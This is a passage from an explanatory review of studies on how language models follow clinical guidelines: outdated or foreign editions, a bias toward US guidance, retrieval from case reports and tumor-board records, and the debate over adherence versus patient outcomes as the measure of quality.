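Without the monograph, the models sometimes used local terms while applying American rules. For a British patient, a plan might mention NHS pathways, a 999 call or Hartmann's solution (a British name for a common intravenous fluid) but use a US threshold for treatment. A clinician who skimmed such a plan could easily mistake it for British advice.

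Even with the right monograph in the prompt, 23% of plans for international patients were still non-adherent, so lack of knowledge was not the only obstacle. The gap between US and international patients nearly closed for most of the larger Flash models, so the two Flash Lite models probably account for much of the remaining gap. The researchers did not test excerpts on these cases, but excerpts might help here as they did on the core benchmark.

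Web search achieved less than a third of the available gain on cases where the advice had changed and less than a quarter on international cases. The system searched only once per case and kept two results per query, so it could have missed a recent revision or returned older or American pages.

### What the wrong edition does

In another condition, the researchers gave the models either the superseded edition of the monograph or the edition for the other region. Every model did worse than it had with no monograph. The paper plots these drops without giving numbers, and describes adherence with the outdated edition as "well below baseline". Using the other region's edition sharply lowered adherence for both US and international patients.

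A model that follows instructions will almost inevitably do worse under this design, because each case tests the exact point on which the supplied edition is wrong, and the prompt described that edition as "relevant" without asking the model to check its date or region. In the regional test, the prompt gave the patient's country, so a careful model could have questioned American advice for a British patient. But in the test of outdated advice, the model had to suspect on its own that the guidance had changed.

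Retrieval recall, as normally scored, does not detect outdated editions. A search that returns last year's hypertension monograph counts as a success because it found the right topic. In the accounting identity, that case raises r, the search's success rate, but lowers h, the adherence after a successful search.

The drops do not measure how much harm an outdated library would do to patients in general, because both editions recommend the same care for most patients. Libraries do seem to become outdated quickly, though. If a hospital had copied the 354 US monographs in December 2025 and never updated them, about 40% would have contained at least one clinically outdated recommendation nine months later.

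### When a model gets only the guideline's name

Models also favored American guidance when choosing which scan to order. *Cultural bias in large language models’ ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* uses 30 vignettes about brain and spine imaging in which a US guideline conflicts with one from France, the UK, Canada or Europe. In suspected stroke, for instance, US protocols favor a quick CT scan to rule out bleeding, while French ones favor early MRI.

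When the prompt named no guideline, all three main models gave the US answer in 27 of the 30 cases. When the prompts were in French, they still gave it in 24 to 26. One of the models is French and another is Chinese, so the preference probably comes from the medical text they were all trained on rather than from where their developers work.

The researchers then named the guideline the models should follow, without yet providing its text. Each vignette appeared twice, once with the US guideline and once with the other. Overall accuracy was 58.3% for DeepSeek R1, 56.7% for OpenAI's o3 and 55.0% for Mistral Large. A model that ignored the instruction and always gave the US answer would have scored 50%.

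| Model | US guideline, name only | US guideline, full text | Other guideline, name only | Other guideline, web search | Other guideline, full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.7% | 93.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% | 86.7% |
| o3 | 76.7% | 100% | 36.7% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Mistral Large | 80.0% | 93.3% | 30.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |

Low scores with only the name are therefore weak evidence of whether models follow a guideline they can read. Attaching the guideline as a PDF raised accuracy by 50 to 57 points on non-US guidelines, compared with 7 to 23 points on US ones. This is the same pattern as in the Gemini test, but much stronger. The abstract reports accuracy above 90% for all models with the full text, although Mistral's overall score was 86.7%.

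Web search helped far more here than it helped the Gemini models. Naming the guideline gives the search a precise target, which may explain part of the difference, but the models and search tools also differed. The researchers ran the name-only test through the companies' APIs but the other two tests on their public websites, so the websites' settings may account for some of the improvement.

The study used 30 vignettes, so each one changes a score by more than three percentage points, and the models date from early 2025. The researchers chose only topics on which countries disagree, so the scores do not describe neuroradiology as a whole. They did not attach the wrong country's guideline, so the study does not show whether a model clearly told to follow French guidance would still follow it when given an American document.

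Google's MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small medical model, did even worse when given only the name, following 50.0% of US guidelines and 3.3% of the others in English. Medical training did not remove the preference for US guidelines, though the model's small size may explain its low scores.

### What models remember about old advice

A model could in principle reject an outdated guideline if it remembered the current recommendation and when it replaced the old one. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, tested this with 721 multiple-choice questions based on real guideline revisions. Each question offered the current recommendation, the outdated one, two wrong answers and "I don't know". In the main test, which included no guideline text, GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1%.

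Accuracy fell gradually as guidelines became more recent, with no sudden drop at a model's training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest this is because older guidelines are more common in the training data. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a model knows every guideline published before the cutoff.

The models were much worse at identifying when advice applied. When a question asked what an earlier edition had recommended, accuracy was 25% to 54% of what it was for current advice. The researchers also took guidelines with exactly two editions and asked the models whether the old and the new recommendation each applied in every year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old recommendation to the new one at the right time in 3.6% of cases, and in 78% its answers followed no coherent pattern.

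A model needs dates to identify an outdated guideline. If it learned a threshold of 7.5% in training and the supplied guideline gives 10%, it can detect the disagreement, but it cannot determine which threshold is newer without dates.

Search tools did not reliably fix the problem. With two toolkits, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 scores changed by −3.2 to +5.6 points on current advice and rose by 2.2 to 14.1 points on historical advice. In one failure, the system had found the correct guideline, but a web search had added other documents. The researchers attribute the wrong answer mainly to conflicts among the documents.

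Models may also accept old advice because they tend to agree with whatever the prompt proposes. *Assessing Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) paired each of 195 current recommendations, mostly on infectious disease, with an incompatible "outdated" version. Across 4,290 clinical scenarios, GPT-4o endorsed the current advice 90% of the time but rejected the outdated advice only 39.5% of the time. The outdated versions were invented, so some may have been easier or harder to recognize than real superseded advice.

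In Wu and colleagues' tests, every model given retrieved text became more likely to endorse current advice. But two small models, Ministral 8B and Llama 3 8B, became worse at rejecting the outdated version. A test that measured only agreement with current advice would have missed this decline.

### Old and new advice in the same prompt

A hospital's search may return both the old and updated editions of a guideline. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested a similar situation in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*. For each of 1,709 real revisions, they gave 14 models the old recommendation with evidence from the updated guideline and asked for the current recommendation. Another model, GPT-5, graded whether each answer recognized the change, was clinically correct and included everything that had changed.

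| Model | Recognized the change | Clinically correct | Included the whole change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

Models seldom kept the old advice when they were given both versions and shown which was newer. More often, they adopted part of the change but left out a qualification, such as which patients the new advice covers or how strongly the guideline recommends it. Qwen3 4B kept outdated content in 5.9% of its answers and failed to include the whole change in 41.5%.

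Many of these omissions matter clinically. Two clinicians reviewed 300 of Qwen3 4B's answers and judged 144 incomplete and 61 of those clinically incorrect. The sample deliberately included extra cases of certain kinds of revision, so the proportion may differ in the full set.

Outdated content remained in 10.7% of answers when the guideline had changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation, compared with 3.0% when it had added a new recommendation. A change from "should" to "may" is easy to miss because most of the sentence stays the same.

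### The readiness that helps and harms

Bergamaschi and colleagues point out that the drops with the wrong edition are reassuring in one respect, because they show that models will follow supplied guidance even when it conflicts with their training. A hospital needs models to do this whenever its protocol differs from national advice.

A model that relied on its training over the prompt would resist outdated guidelines, but it would also resist hospital protocols and reject new guidelines, which are the ones a hospital most needs to supply. Medical content alone cannot show which guideline to follow. For the 57-year-old with raised blood pressure, thresholds of 7.5% and 10% are both plausible, and a hospital could have good reasons to set either. The right one for him depends on who issued it, when, and for which patients.

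How much supplying text helps therefore depends on how often it is the right text. For patients whose advice has recently changed, the current monograph raises adherence by an average of 15 points. If an outdated one lowered it by 15 points, more than half of the copies would have to be current for supplying monographs to help these patients on average. If it lowered adherence by 30 points, more than two thirds would have to be current. Outdated monographs don't affect patients whose advice has not changed, so a partly outdated library can still raise average adherence while lowering it for everyone who falls under a revised rule.

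Outdated advice can also be persuasive. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on cancer guidelines, warns that a model may support a superseded treatment with evidence that was valid under earlier standards. A doctor who checks the citation would find a real trial, even though the recommendation is now wrong.

### Checking version and region

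The most direct safeguard is to keep the wrong edition out of the prompt. Developers can store each document's issuer, country, publication date and status as separate fields, and use ordinary software to exclude superseded and foreign editions before the search begins. None of these studies measured how well such a filter works. The gains with the right edition were 15.0 and 18.9 points, which is roughly what a perfect filter could preserve on similar cases.

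The software should not always prefer the newest document. A hospital's 2024 antibiotic protocol may still take precedence over a 2025 national guideline, and a partial update may replace two recommendations and leave forty in force. The software therefore needs a record of which document replaces which, and somebody has to maintain that record.

Developers can also tell the model which text to prefer. Zeng and colleagues tested this by instructing Qwen3 4B to prioritize the updated evidence over conflicting older advice.

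| Outcome | Standard prompt | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Clinically correct | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Kept outdated content | 5.9% | 4.3% |
| Mixed old and new advice | 4.5% | 2.7% |
| Included the whole change | 58.5% | 59.3% |

Only the first three improvements were statistically significant. The instruction takes little effort to add and is worth including, but it relies on the prompt already containing the current text and on the model being able to identify that text as current. The experiment did not test whether the model could work out which version applied to a patient.

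A harder test would give a model one document, today's date and the patient's country, and let it answer that the document does not apply. Bergamaschi and colleagues could run this test by adding a few lines to their prompt. If the check worked, adherence with the wrong edition would return to the baseline without a document. They would also have to test the right edition, because the model might start rejecting current guidelines too.

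Software could also check the library for conflicting guidelines before the model is given any cases. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) proposes converting recommendations into pairs of conditions and actions, so that software can find guidelines that recommend incompatible actions for the same patient. Applied to two editions of the hypertension guideline, this method should flag patients with a risk between 7.5% and 10%. It could not show which edition is right without the date, but a clinician could resolve the conflict once so that the model doesn't have to resolve it in every case.

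Training can also help. Wu and colleagues trained models on pairs of answers to prefer current advice over outdated advice, and combined this with retrieval. The combination gave the best overall results for every model they trained. On their measure of how often a model contradicts itself about the two versions of the advice, Llama 3 8B scored 0.45 originally, 0.70 with retrieval alone and 0.26 with both. But a learned preference for particular recommendations goes out of date when the guidelines are next revised. A hospital would then have to retrain the model, which retrieval was supposed to make unnecessary.

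## Patients whom the guideline does not settle

Even a current guideline for the right country does not settle how to treat every patient. Some patients have a disease so rare that nobody has written a guideline for it. Some have several conditions whose guidelines recommend incompatible treatments, and others have tried every treatment the guideline lists. A patient may also be much older or frailer than the people in the trials behind the guideline.

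Adherence cannot be measured for some of these patients because the guideline has no recommendation to match. For others, measuring it is misleading because the guideline gives a clear answer that a good doctor would reject. Three recent studies did not rely on adherence alone to evaluate models. One used the treatment described in a published case, another used the decision of a hospital's specialists, and the third used the judgement of physicians who read the patient's record.

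### Questions made from case reports

*When Cases Get Rare* presents OGCaReBench, a benchmark of 639 questions drawn from case reports, which are articles in which doctors describe unusual patients. The researchers chose reports published after 2022 that few other articles had cited, because a much-cited case may already have changed standard practice. They used GPT-5.2 to turn each report into a question about the next step in care, including the patient's history and the reasons the standard options won't work. They then used Claude 4 Opus to alter details such as the patient's age and to add unrelated illnesses.

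Eight physicians rated the questions from 1 to 5 for realism and correctness, and the researchers kept those that scored 4 or 5. The rating instructions did not include comparing each question with current guidelines, so those guidelines may settle some of the questions after all.

The models answered in their own words, and GPT-5.2 judged whether the main recommendation matched what the doctors in the report had done. An answer that mentioned the right procedure only as a second choice counted as wrong. Physicians agreed with 93% of 100 sampled verdicts.

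The table shows results for four of the nine models, using the search method that found the most source reports. In the "Source report" (oracle) condition, the model receives the report the question is based on.

| Model | Unaided | One retrieved report | Five retrieved reports | Source report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56.0% | 76.8% | 82.2% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.6% | 71.8% | 76.7% | 86.5% |
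| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.9% | 69.2% | 72.6% | 82.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 37.1% | 63.4% | 59.8% | 78.7% |

With five reports, GPT-5.2 gained 26 points, which removed about 60% of its errors. The benefit also depended on how the model used the collection. Ordinary o4-mini scored 51.8% unaided and 77.2% when given five reports, while a version that ran its own searches scored 53.5%.

### Similar cases, or the same case

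The 53,617 reports that the model searches include the source report for every question, so the model can read the answer when the search finds that report. The paper presents retrieval as a way to consult similar cases, but a doctor with a new patient has no source report to find.

The accounting identity gives a rough idea of how much the other reports contributed. The search ranked the source report first for 64.3% of the questions. Suppose that the source report has its full effect whenever the search finds it, and that any other report has no effect. GPT-5.2 should then score

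0.643 × 89.8 + 0.357 × 56.0 = 77.7%

with one retrieved report, and it scored 76.8%. The same calculation comes within two points of the observed score for all nine models. Reports on merely similar patients therefore seem to have added very little. They may have helped by a few points if the questions on which the search failed were harder to begin with. Deleting each question's source report from the collection and running the test again would settle this, and would also be much closer to a doctor's real situation.

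Even with the source report, GPT-5.2 got about one question in ten wrong. When another model classified such errors by GPT-5.2 and three other leading models, more than 40% came from doing something other than what the question asked, such as adding treatments to the one in the report. Some of those answers may have been reasonable, because the answer key records what one team did for one patient and the researchers acknowledge that a question can have more than one good answer. Doctors are also more likely to publish a treatment that worked. GPT-5.2's score of 89.8% therefore shows close agreement with published precedents, which is weaker than evidence of good care.

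None of the conditions supplied a guideline, so the benchmark cannot show whether a model would wrongly apply the closest guideline to a patient it doesn't fit.

### HemaGuide and the tumor board

At a tumor board, specialists from several fields meet to agree on a cancer patient's treatment. Zoller, Kalz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent*, used such decisions at Heidelberg University Hospital to test HemaGuide, a system for blood cancers. A language model first converts the patient's documents into a structured form and expands the clinical question. The system then chooses one of three routes:

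- Standard cases receive a flowchart that the researchers prepared from guidelines and the hospital's own procedures.
- Advanced cases also receive similar past cases, drawn from more than 2,000 tumor board discussions, and summaries of published research.
- Cases with genetic findings go through tools that assess each mutation and search for matching treatments.

The researchers tested six models alone and inside HemaGuide on 45 complex cases, split equally among leukemias, lymphomas and plasma cell disorders such as myeloma. Four physicians scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six criteria without knowing which system had produced them. The paper calls the physicians expert hematologists, but its methods section describes them as residents, two in their first or second year of training.

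Two of the six criteria were compliance with guidelines and fit to the patient, meaning whether the answer took account of earlier treatments, the state of the disease and other relevant illnesses. The main text reports that both improved but gives no separate scores for them. Averaged over all six criteria, the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 3.21 alone and 4.22 inside HemaGuide. Smaller open models gained the most, and the best proprietary models gained less. Models working alone often gave the same wrong recommendation on every run, so they scored well for consistency but badly for agreement with the tumor board.

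This comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from retrieval, because HemaGuide also reorganizes the record, rewrites the question, corrects risk categories by rule and chooses a route. Reorganizing the record might have helped on its own, as hand-written summaries did in the Berlin heart valve study.

The past cases also came from the hospital whose decisions counted as the correct answers. The software excluded documents about the same patient, but a model could still pick up the board's preferences from its other decisions. This is less worrying because HemaGuide, using the Heidelberg case collection, also agreed with a Munich hospital's tumor board on 81.8% of 555 cases from that hospital. But the researchers report no unaided baseline for the Munich cases, so the figure doesn't measure a gain.

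### Guideline text on standard and advanced cases

A smaller experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the guideline text. Zoller and colleagues took 15 of the 45 cases, five for each route, and ran them with different parts of the system switched on. Two hematologists, who did not know which parts were on, compared the recommendations with the tumor board's.

| What the model received | Standard cases correct | Advanced cases correct |
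|---|---|---|
| No tools or retrieved text | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Guideline flowcharts only | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Past cases and literature, with the expanded question | – | 4 of 5 |

The flowcharts raised agreement by 100 points on standard cases and by 20 on advanced ones. Few studies directly compare how much guidance helps on patients it covers and on patients it mostly does not, and here it helped more on the first group, as expected. The difference is partly due to case selection, because the researchers chose standard cases that guidelines could solve. Each group also has only five cases.

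The unaided score of zero probably exaggerates the gain on standard cases. In another of the study's tests, gpt-oss-120b alone gave a correct recommendation in 3.5 to 7.5 of 15 complex cases, depending on the type of cancer. Grading was stricter in the smaller experiment, where a recommendation needed 8 of 10 points for the choice of drugs, the aim of treatment, and dosing suited to the patient, so a model could choose the right drugs and still fail.

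The tumor board is an imperfect standard too. Across all the study's tests, about half of HemaGuide's disagreements with the boards involved a different drug regimen that was still consistent with guidelines. A test of guideline adherence would have counted those answers as correct.

### Recommendations that matched the guideline but not the physicians

The opposite problem arises when physicians reject a recommendation that follows the guideline. Lu, Miller and colleagues studied intensive care patients in San Diego who were at high risk of needing a breathing tube (*Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, 2025). Doctors can often avoid the tube by giving high-flow oxygen through the nose or noninvasive ventilation, in which a machine assists breathing, usually through a mask.

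A statistical model estimated which option was more likely to help each patient avoid intubation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was then given that estimate, the patient's notes and measurements, and a summary of two guidelines, and made its own recommendation. It always had the summary, so the study has no baseline without the guidelines.

Three critical care physicians reviewed 20 of the 1,261 cases. Nineteen recommendations (95%) matched the guidelines, but the physicians agreed overall with only 13 (65%). At least six of the seven recommendations they disagreed with therefore followed the guidelines. The researchers chose varied and difficult cases, including some in which Claude and the statistical model disagreed, so these rates may not apply to ordinary patients.

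The 65% also makes the physicians look more united than they were. Individually, they agreed with 17, 14 and 15 of the recommendations, an average of 77%. The paper doesn't explain how it combined their opinions into an overall figure lower than any one physician's.

In several disagreements, Claude had missed a reason to avoid noninvasive ventilation, such as right-sided heart failure, vomiting blood, or confusion. In others, either treatment could have been acceptable. Three explanations contained incorrect statements, all clinically significant, and six left out important clinical information.

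The physicians rated the possible harm from errors in 11 cases:

| Likelihood of harm | Cases | Possible extent of harm | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | None | 4 |
| Medium | 3 | Mild or moderate | 5 |
| High | 1 | Severe, including death | 2 |

These ratings describe what could happen if someone acted on the errors. The researchers used past records, so no patient received treatment because of Claude's advice.

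The gap between 95% and 65% is weaker evidence against the guidelines than it first appears, because the summary focused on when to use each treatment and the researchers chose not to emphasize contraindications. Some contraindications, such as a patient's current mental state, have to be checked at the bedside, and the planned tool would ask the clinician to do this. Claude could therefore follow the summary and still miss a danger that fuller instructions would have covered. A more complete summary might have prevented some of the disagreements, though not those where physicians differed among themselves.

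### The case against adherence as a target

Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should judge medical AI by what happens to patients after treatment, and rely less on guidelines and expert opinion. They examined 789 published language-model evaluations that nominally involved treatment and found that 702 (89%) used a guideline or human opinion as the standard of correctness.

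They object to guidelines for several reasons. Guidelines set general professional standards, and the committees that write them keep the decision trees simple enough for people to use, which leaves out many unusual circumstances. The committees also take years to write guidelines and update them infrequently. In the United States, following a guideline can help protect a doctor from a malpractice claim, although departing from one is not in itself malpractice. An answer that is easy to defend may therefore not be the best one for the patient.

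One of Kaul and Khurshid's examples is an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen legs who had trouble taking all her medicines. The swelling was a side effect of diltiazem, one of her heart drugs. She took furosemide to reduce it, but that worsened her low potassium, for which she took another drug. Her physician stopped the diltiazem, cut the furosemide and simplified her pills, which successfully treated both her heart condition and the swelling. OpenEvidence, an AI service that cites guidelines and other medical literature, recommended more furosemide and two additional types of drug. Guidelines seldom cover a problem like this, because solving it means working back through earlier prescriptions instead of moving on to the next step. But this is a single case, chosen to make a point, so it shows that this kind of error is possible but not how common it is.

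Kaul and Khurshid also cite large studies in which doctors followed guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time, and they accept that lack of knowledge explains some of the departures. Critics and defenders of adherence can both use this figure, because it doesn't show why doctors departed from the guidelines. A model that follows guidelines would improve care if doctors depart from them mainly because they don't know them, but it would often make care worse if doctors depart mainly because they know something about the patient.

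### The case for keeping it

The main reply is that guidelines give everyone the same standard, so a reviewer can check whether a plan follows it and two hospitals can compare their results. Expert opinion is harder to reproduce. The three San Diego physicians reviewed the same 20 recommendations and individually accepted between 70% and 85% of them, and a different tumor board might have chosen other regimens for the Heidelberg patients.

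Patient outcomes matter more than either, but they are hard to use for judging individual recommendations because a patient's record can't show what would have happened under a different treatment. Among the San Diego patients for whom the system recommended high-flow oxygen, 24% of the 188 who received it later needed a breathing tube, compared with 53% of the 17 who received noninvasive ventilation. The recommendation may have been good, or doctors may have chosen noninvasive ventilation for patients who were already sicker. After adjustment for age, severity and other factors, the difference was no longer statistically significant (odds ratio 0.68, 95% interval 0.46 to 1.01).

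Randomized trials avoid most of this problem, and Kaul and Khurshid want evaluations to use them where possible. They concede that trials mainly measure average effects and often have artificial entry criteria. These limits are serious for the patients discussed here. Guidelines often contain little advice on a rare disease or a fourth round of treatment because few trials have covered it, so outcome data are scarcest where an alternative to adherence would be most useful.

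Kaul and Khurshid also consider the objection that medical AI must conform to guidelines before hospitals can use it. They answer that this status quo should be improved, because much medical evidence is uncertain and AI should help resolve the uncertainty. They recommend a gradual shift towards outcomes, so their position is compatible with checking adherence in the meantime.

The three studies give more support to the criticism that guidelines leave out many patients than to the criticism that they change slowly. HemaGuide's flowcharts solved one in five advanced cases, and the San Diego physicians rejected at least six recommendations that followed the guidelines. None of the studies measured what happens when a guideline lags behind new evidence. OGCaReBench shows that models can use a source other than guidelines, but its best results depend on finding the patient's own case report.

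The studies give less support to dropping adherence as a measure. Each one replaced or supplemented it with a standard that also has problems: a single published case, one hospital's specialists, or three physicians who often disagreed. Adherence remains a good measure for patients whose care a guideline clearly settles. For other patients, an overall adherence score doesn't show whether a model ignored a recommendation or had good reason to reject it. Evaluators could first ask clinicians whether any guideline applies, then report these cases separately, with the reason for each departure.

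A trial could at least show whether a system helps patients on average. The HemaGuide team is preparing one to test whether its system improves the quality of care and long-term outcomes, according to the German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ) announcement *New AI system provides treatment recommendations for complex blood cancers*. To show whether retrieval caused any improvement, the trial would also need a group whose doctors use the same model without the flowcharts, past cases and literature.
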